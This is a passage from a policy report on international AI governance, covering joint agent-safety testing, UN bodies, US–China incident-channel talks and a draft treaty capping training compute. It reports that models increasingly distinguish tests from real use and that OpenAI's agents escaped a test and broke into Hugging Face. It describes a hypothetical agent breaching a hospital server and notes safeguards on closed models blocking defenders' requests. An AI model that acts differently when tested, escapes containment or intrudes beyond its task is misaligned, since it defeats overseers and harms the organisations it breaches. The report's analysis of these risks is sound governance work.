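The network published the results of its third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The researchers gave two agents about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, and scored how often each agent behaved safely. France and Kenya wrote some of the tasks and tools, and several institutes translated the material and checked the results in their own languages.

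The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tests. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise, where models only held conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the real drop may be smaller. But the results suggest that a model trained to refuse a harmful question may still carry out a harmful task.

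Overall, agents behaved slightly more safely in English than in the other languages, but the ranking of languages varied by model and type of task. The UN scientific panel reports a clearer pattern elsewhere, with models giving unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. One possible explanation for the mixed result is that a simple pass-or-fail score counts an agent as safe even if it fails to commit fraud only because it misunderstood a request in, for example, Telugu. The institutes recommended that reviewers also record whether an agent reasoned consistently and whether it invented facts.

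The researchers also had two AI models grade the agents, because people take a long time to read everything an agent has done. The first grader disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the second in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all of the first grader's errors had been lenient, an agent that was safe 40% of the time would have scored 63%. A gap of a few points between two languages in such a grader's scores is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference in safety.

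Britain led the other half of the joint testing, on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers ran two openly available models on the same public tests, first with identical settings and then changing one setting at a time. One model did worse at higher "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes, though a stronger model might have used the extra tokens better.

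Two competent laboratories can publish very different scores for the same agent if they allow it different numbers of attempts. For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries, a laboratory that allows one attempt reports 20%, while a laboratory that allows ten and counts any success reports 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to the danger from a criminal who can keep trying.

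The agents also ran into software faults in their test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable another way, but a laboratory with more reliable equipment might have found the same agents more capable.

The joint exercises tested methods of evaluating models. The institutes used public benchmarks and did not name the models, so the results give little information about how dangerous any particular frontier model is. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 a year later evaluated the dangers of a particular model. The joint exercises make it easier for other governments to judge such an assessment and for another laboratory to repeat it.

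### What a country without an institute gains

A country without an institute can use methods and software that others have paid for. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which members completed for a meeting in Seoul in July. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, record settings and find errors. In a companion article, the French institute advises testers with little money to first identify the decision the result will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. A ministry with three technical staff could follow that advice when buying an AI system for its hospitals.

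Because Kenya is a member, the joint testing of AI agents included Kiswahili and tasks written by Kenyans. This matters because fraud depends on local habits. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that an East African scam using mobile money and a local language may get past model safeguards designed elsewhere.

A country outside the network has no right to ask for a test, and it can't inspect a model before release unless the developer agrees. It may also learn that a model is dangerous without learning how. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible but to withhold sensitive details about weapons, hacking and ways around model safeguards. That caution is sensible, though it means the country must take the testers' word for some of their conclusions.

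A country also needs people who can act on a warning. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, as cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Only a small part of this difference is due to there being more high-income countries than low-income ones.

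### Two scientific assessments

Governments at Bletchley commissioned what is now the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he explains that it was inspired by the UN's climate panel and has an advisory panel of experts from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. These experts comment on drafts, but the scientists who write the report decide what to publish. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slower but makes it harder for them to disown the conclusions later. The United States backed the first AI report in January 2025 but declined to back the second.

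That second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. They found that AI was improving quickly at mathematics, coding and independent work but still failed at some simple tasks. Several companies had added model safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help beginners make biological weapons. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. They saw early signs of the abilities it would require, but not yet at a level that would make it possible.

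The UN has its own body to assess AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by a resolution of 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the UN (2026). They include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. When the General Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, 117 countries approved them, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

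The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers who controls AI in more detail than the Safety Report does. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models that year. They also designed most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly saw the results that developers chose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess a frontier model.

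The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, acting may be too late. The panel's own timing illustrates the problem. Its report came out on 1 July, and in the same month OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. The panel can publish short briefs in between, and will need to do so to keep up with developments.

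Governments shouldn't treat the UN panel's assessment and the Safety Report as independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio leads both and the panel cites the report. Neither body can make a company hand over data, so both depend largely on public information. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI, and with it much of the risk that an AI incident will lead to conflict between states. A shared assessment by Americans, Chinese and Russians might have been most valuable on that risk.

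Their main contribution is to spare governments an initial argument over the facts. A minister in a small country can cite a report that experts from the rival powers helped write, which is harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda. The panel is allowed to describe policies but not to recommend them, so governments still have to decide how to respond to the evidence.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

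The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China or India.

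Signatories to the Council of Europe's convention on AI must ratify it to become parties. It comes into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. So far only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, and the EU does not count toward the three because it is not a member.

Even in force, the convention would have limited effect on frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities, but each party can decide how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will cover them through its AI Act, so ratification adds little for a company that already follows that law. Norway will apply the convention's main obligations to companies, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". The convention also exempts activities that protect national security, all national defence matters, and most research on systems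 that are not yet in use. The unreleased agent in the Medicare breach would be a borderline case, because the research exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights.

The parties to the convention would report their progress to a conference, but no inspectors would check their reports. The convention could still help individuals, because it requires ways for people to complain when AI has violated their rights. It was written for harms such as an unfair automated decision about a welfare payment, and is better suited to addressing those than to preventing a laboratory accident.

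### Arguments at the United Nations

The General Assembly's 2025 resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It is open to every UN member and adopts no rules. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI. The meeting gave them a first chance to question the countries whose companies build the models.

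The Security Council, unlike the Dialogue, can order states to act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the Council's meeting on 23 September was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, saying that they had chosen to race and could choose to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues' race model suggests that a single company has less freedom to slow down than this implies, though companies would have more if they agreed to slow down together.

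The company leaders who spoke wanted governments to cooperate. Altman asked for common standards, quick incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

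The US and Chinese governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), he called for a global system based on consensus, with technical standards and emergency measures.

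Britain took a position between them. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and companies were transparent, and prepare better for accidents, Xinhua reported. He thought countries would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Russia agreed with the United States on one point, that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

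The Security Council meeting produced no binding decision, and probably could not have, since the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, both have a veto. The Council could make a measure legally binding if all five permanent members already supported it, but it can't impose limits on either country.

### Why the United States objects

Kratsios's main argument was that each country's representatives should make the rules for their own people. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he told the Council, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). A UN body would give a say over American companies to governments that Americans can't vote out, some of which hold no free elections. He also said the United States had already acted to keep frontier AI safe, so rapid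 progress was no reason to pause or add global structures.

Competition with China is another reason. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there. A global limit would restrict the leader more than it would restrict countries with no frontier developers, which would have most of the votes. American officials also expect a large bureaucracy to slow the spread of useful technology. At New Delhi in February, Kratsios had warned against putting AI under centralised control.

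The accountability argument is strong against a body that could stop a training run. It is much weaker against shared warnings, because a warning gives a state information but no power over American companies. It also doesn't address the problem Australia had in the Medicare case, where the developer was abroad, so telling each country to protect its own people is good advice mainly for countries where the developers are.

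American policy has changed with the administration. At an earlier Council meeting, in December 2024, the United States called for a global consensus and promoted the network of AI institutes, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. China was already opposing rules made by a few countries. It has consistently supported the UN, but this also serves its interests, because a consensus-based system would let it block anything it disliked.

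The United States still cooperates where nobody can overrule it. It belongs to the network, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and has begun separate talks with China. Its objection allows joint tests and incident warnings but rules out, for now, any UN agency with power over frontier developers.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together a smaller group of about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, partly by video link, to launch the Paris Call for AI Security. The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

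The Call deals with several gaps that the Medicare breach exposed. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the main promises:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common way to assess frontier models, using the work of the network of institutes. It will cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
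- They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in one public place.
- They will strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and consider a special mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts assess their systems and have a way to shut them down.
- Governments will clarify who pays for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and set up secure channels for whistleblowers.

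A public collection of comparable results would help countries that can't run the tests themselves. The promise on incidents is less definite, because it leaves open whether a delay as long as Australia's would still be acceptable. The French presidency's statement includes no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The companies' signatures still matter because developers have the information that governments need. But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, and these promises don't cover developers that never signed.

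The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but none of the three countries was among the first to sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchange on risk assessment but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to access markets. His proposal resembles the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol. Several of the first signatories belong to the EU's single market, so the EU as a whole would have to impose the condition for it to be effective there.

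### Bridgetown and the dispute over access

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers did not intend to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) explains that each country would keep its own system but use common terms and comparable assessments, and that states would share lessons from serious incidents.

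The proposed framework may be modest enough to survive American objections. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Head Topics. But Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

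Poorer countries have complained for years that rich countries discuss how to restrain AI while much of the world has hardly begun to use it, and this complaint was unusually prominent in Bridgetown. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, warned that inequality would grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stayed in a few wealthy regions, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. She wants investment in local infrastructure, training and data.

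Safety rules can make the inequality worse. If only a few companies can afford the required tests, their competitors in poorer countries may give up. If governments restrict open-weight models because criminals can misuse them, a university in Nairobi may lose its best way to adapt a model to local languages and keep sensitive data at home. Export controls on chips, which the United States defends on security grounds, can have a similar effect on countries that pose no security threat.

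Faster access to AI without protection would leave poorer countries with more AI in their banks and hospitals but few people able to respond when it fails. Some investments can improve both access and safety. The same computers and trained staff can adapt a model to a local language and test its safeguards. But a government that is short of money may spend it all on adaptation, so a fund for access will not automatically improve safety.

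Mottley also demanded that a laboratory pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government be able to switch off any AI system it had bought. The switch would help protect Barbados from the systems it chose to install, but it would not stop an agent running on a server in California. Barbados is too small to get such terms from a large supplier on its own, but many small countries using the same contract might succeed.

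Guterres has proposed a global fund to build AI capacity, with an initial target of about $3 billion. The Bridgetown declaration names no donors. The UN already supports a network of 27 training and research centres in five regions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for AI to spread faster in the global South, dpa-AFX reports.

The Montreal Protocol's fund shows that rich countries will pay when they need something in return, as they needed China and India to take part. Most poorer countries have less to bargain with over AI because they don't build frontier models. They can offer more help against misuse, since criminals can run a downloaded model from almost anywhere, and police who can find them protect people in rich countries too.

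## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

The United States and China have been talking directly about AI risk since 2024, mostly in short meetings around summits. By early December 2026 they had produced one written sentence about nuclear weapons, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and some spoken promises that are hard to interpret.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

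President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The delegations were also poorly matched, since technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. No second round took place before Biden left office.

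Biden and Xi got further on a much narrower point in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing published an equivalent sentence. Neither government can check the other's launch software, but leaders have little reason to hand this decision to a machine unless they expect a surprise attack to kill them and want a system that can retaliate without them. The statement also allows AI in the warning systems that inform the decision, so a president could still order a launch because of an AI's false alarm.

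Little further cooperation followed until President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (*China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, The Straits Times). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Hackers were an obvious shared worry, because Anthropic had recently withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from public release to stop them from exploiting it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

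The first session came four months later, when Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed the risks and benefits of AI during trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On the morning of 24 September, before his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

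### The September agreement in two versions

The White House published its account late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences. Xinhua published China's account the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

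| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The countries "agreed to establish" a dialogue on AI |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

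The two versions agree on nearly everything except what to call the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The American term describes "the applicable emerging technologies", according to the reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but nobody has explained which technologies are applicable. If the channel ever opens, the two governments might therefore disagree about whether it covers an incident such as a simple program shutting down a port, which Beijing could count as AI but Washington might not count as super intelligence.

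Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, with Bessent and He in charge. They meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, which the officials in Geneva could not easily do. But neither specializes in AI, and they also have to settle tariffs before a trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. Either side could delay safety talks to win concessions on trade.

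The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That may help when an AI incident looks like an attack.

### What was written and what was said in Shenzhen

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the next summit to lead to the two countries exchanging their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This would have been a substantial step, because neither government has said publicly that it has shared such methods with the other.

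Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese government's written account, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) reports that Trump wanted to expand cooperation in farm products, energy and AI. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but none of this sets tasks or deadlines on AI.

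Bessent made a stronger claim afterwards, telling the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

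The first version would cover a ship's defences, which may have to shoot down a missile faster than a sailor can react, but the other two versions might not cover them. "Involved" is also vague, since a commander who approves 200 targets in ten minutes is involved in all 200 decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations without clear limits. Bessent's promise covers much more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but the Lima sentence is the firmer commitment until Beijing confirms the promise in writing.

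On the same day as Bessent's announcement, Trump told reporters that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the summit he had attacked "any form of globalist regulation", which can be consistent with joint guardrails because a bargain between two governments isn't a global rule. But "guardrails" could mean anything from the incident channel to limits on training, and Beijing has not used the word in its account of the meeting.

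It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Korea Times thought in September that by this the White House meant the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. In early December there was no public confirmation of either a separate meeting of officials or a working channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

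### How an incident channel would have to work

The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, compared the need for a channel to the Cold War line between the White House and the Kremlin. The 1963 hotline was simpler, because the people who used it already controlled the weapons they were discussing. With AI, a private company is likely to know about an incident before its government does. A warning would therefore have to pass through five steps:

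1. *The company tells its own government.* The United States has no general federal duty to do so. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and the 15-day reports go to a state emergency office. China has since November 2025 required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule mainly covers organisations that suffer an incident, and it may miss a developer whose agent causes one abroad.
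2. *Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.* The governments have announced no threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, while Paul Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger, VOA reports. Triolo's version would produce far more warnings, including many about harmless intrusions.
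3. *A named office sends the warning.* Nobody has publicly named one. Greer said that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to contact, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulators. If nuclear command systems were affected, Melanie Sisson of Brookings would want the message to reach both leaders quickly.
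4. *The receiving government acts.* It has to answer, find the affected computers and hold off any retaliation while it investigates. The two governments have not said how quickly either must reply or whether it must report back.
5. *Both sides protect their secrets.* The warning has to be detailed enough to be useful without giving away how to repeat the attack. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on this, but no rules are public.

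Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kinds of notice each side would give. In the announced agreement, the two countries therefore agree that a channel should exist but leave all five steps undecided.

The fourth step has failed between the two countries before. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take their calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases, Chinese leaders seem to have wanted to settle their position before talking. That takes too long when software is still doing damage, so technicians would need permission to exchange facts before their leaders agree on what to say.

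### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company asks an unreleased AI agent to collect data on a drug's side effects. The company's monitoring then shows that the agent has broken into a server at a hospital in Wuhan. Engineers shut the agent down, but a program it left on the server is still running and slowing the system that stores patients' scans.

The company calls officials in Washington. Nobody has been hurt, but a hospital is at risk, so the officials decide to send a warning. They list the addresses of the affected machines, the time of the break-in, what the agent changed and how to remove the program. They also say the break-in was an accident and name an engineer who can answer questions. A duty officer in Beijing contacts the hospital, which disconnects the server, moves urgent scans to another system and checks whether anyone's records have changed. If done well,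 this could take a few hours, whereas Australia waited 83 days to learn of the Medicare breach.

Washington would find it hardest to disclose how the agent got into the hospital's systems. If the agent used a previously unknown software flaw, American hospitals may be running the same software. Chinese rules require software makers to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services use those flaws. But if Washington kept quiet, someone else could get into the hospital's systems the same way. Washington could tell the hospital which service to switch off, tell the software's maker about the flaw, and give Beijing the details once a fix was available.

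Chinese investigators would also ask whether the claim of an accident was a cover for spying. They could check the warning against the hospital's logs. They would have good reason to believe the warning if it listed actions they had not yet found, but they might trust Washington less than before if it left out actions that appeared in the logs.

A hypothetical example shows why prompt company reporting matters. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect Washington to send a warning for 80% of real accidents, and to send a false one for 10% of deliberate attacks. A warning would then lower their estimate to 5%, while silence would raise it to 66%. If they expected warnings for only 20% of accidents, a warning would lower it only to 18%, and silence would raise it only to 33%. The worst case is a channel that the other side wrongly thinks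 is reliable, because most accidents would then pass without a warning and look like attacks. The two governments should therefore have company reporting in place before they promise each other much.

The channel would do much less to stop the criminal if the agent ran on a downloaded Chinese model, because the Chinese developer would not know about the break-in and Beijing would have nothing to report. The victim's government could still use the channel to ask, for example, whether the other side recognised an address or a piece of code.

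### The chip restrictions of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department introduced rules restricting remote Chinese access to certain advanced chips and servers in data centres outside China. Earlier controls had mainly covered shipments of hardware, so a Chinese company could rent chips in another country and use them over the internet.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American chip curbs, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later that month. Bessent's Treasury was among the departments that helped draft the curbs, so the official whom Beijing is supposed to trust with accident warnings is also working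 to deny China the chips it wants.

The timing could easily have ended the talks, since China had already stopped nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan. But Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the administration, which gives it a reason to stay close to Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has indeed favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only older chips, but warned that if the United States sold none, "they'll make them themselves".

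Roytburg reports that loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. Greer said that the most advanced chips were not part of those talks and called them "the crown jewels of American technology". The two sides therefore have different ideas of what a safety agreement could include. Washington wants to exchange warnings without negotiating over chips. But Beijing has less reason to make a major concession on safety if it gets nothing on the issue it cares about most.

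The rules may also have a downside for safety. A data centre in another country can keep records of who rents its chips and how much computing they use, and the host government could demand those records. If Chinese companies move that work to domestic chips, outsiders will probably see less of it. The restrictions should still slow some Chinese training, at least until China can supply enough chips of its own. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind".

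### Copying, cyberattacks and the hope of winning

In the spring the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. One suspected method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. This suspicion makes it harder for the two countries to exchange testing methods. If an American company explained how it detects dangerous requests, it might also help a competitor disguise the queries used to copy its model. But the two sides could start by exchanging less sensitive material, such as the format of a test report or a description of an old incident.

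Bessent also said that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. British and American testers found weak safeguards in Kimi K3, which gives him some support. But in the most prominent AI attack of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help with the response. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Each country's models can therefore be both a danger and a defence, and a country's lead in AI does not protect its companies from accidents with its own models.

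A deeper obstacle is that both sides may expect to win the AI race. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that countries tend to go to war when both expect to win. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth 0, and an agreement to slow down is worth 5 to each. If both think they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects 6 from racing and turns the agreement down. They can't both be right, because their estimates add up to 120%.

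A shared danger can change that calculation. If racing also carries a risk *r* of a disaster worth 0 to both, each country expects 6 × (1 − *r*). Once *r* is above one in six, the agreement is better for both, even if they stay overconfident. Evidence about loss of control might therefore do more for a joint slowdown than an argument about who is ahead. An incident channel avoids this problem because either country can warn the other about a hospital without giving up its chance of winning. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, speaking at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, said September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. His forecast seems reasonable for limits on AI but pessimistic for incident warnings.

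### What each side suspects

Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the 28 countries that had just formed AI partnerships with China in Shanghai, and predicted more American controls. The controls of November will have strengthened that view. They also expected such controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. A more favourable commentary on China Economic Net (2026) said the dialogue could reduce misjudgements, but blamed technology and trade barriers for shrinking the room for cooperation.

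On the American side, Roytburg suggests that Beijing can use talk of human control to present itself as the responsible power while it seeks relief from the chip controls. China also wants more from the dialogue than a warning line. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration rejects that role, so American officials have reason to suspect that China will use small bilateral steps to argue for larger global ones.

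Either government may also fear that the other is using the talks to buy time. American officials could worry that a joint pause would let Chinese companies catch up. Chinese officials could worry that polite meetings would keep Beijing from retaliating while Washington tightened the chip rules. The agreements so far give little reason for the American worry, because a warning line doesn't slow anyone's research. The Chinese worry is better founded, since the November rules were issued while the dialogue was under way.

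The fear of exposing secrets is harder to address. A useful warning reveals that a system exists and some of what it can do. A company might accept that to protect a hospital, but an army will be much more reluctant to explain what its experimental agent was doing in another country's network. Military accidents are also the most likely to look like attacks, and if the channel covers only civilian companies, the two governments would have to rely on their military lines to discuss them.

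## Proposed treaties to limit frontier AI and how they would be checked

The dialogue between Washington and Beijing deals with warnings about accidents and does not limit how powerful an AI system either country may build. Researchers have written the detailed plans for such limits. The fullest is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group whose staff believe that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's text and a commentary on each article.

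### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Members would promise never to develop artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows which model would be the first capable of this, members would also stop making general-purpose AI more capable, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing models.

The case for the treaty rests on the possibility of disaster. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they argue that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. The 10% figure summarizes opinions, and someone who thinks the true risk is far lower could reasonably reject the treaty. The treaty would also have large downsides. Those listed in the draft include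 lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets.

The central rule is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and nobody could put more than 10^23 FLOP into further training of an existing model. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, for instance for medical systems and self-driving cars. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took 66 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and Kimi K2 Thinking took four times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because models trained with a given amount of compute get better every year. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what its members already had and made them scrap dozens of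 large warships.

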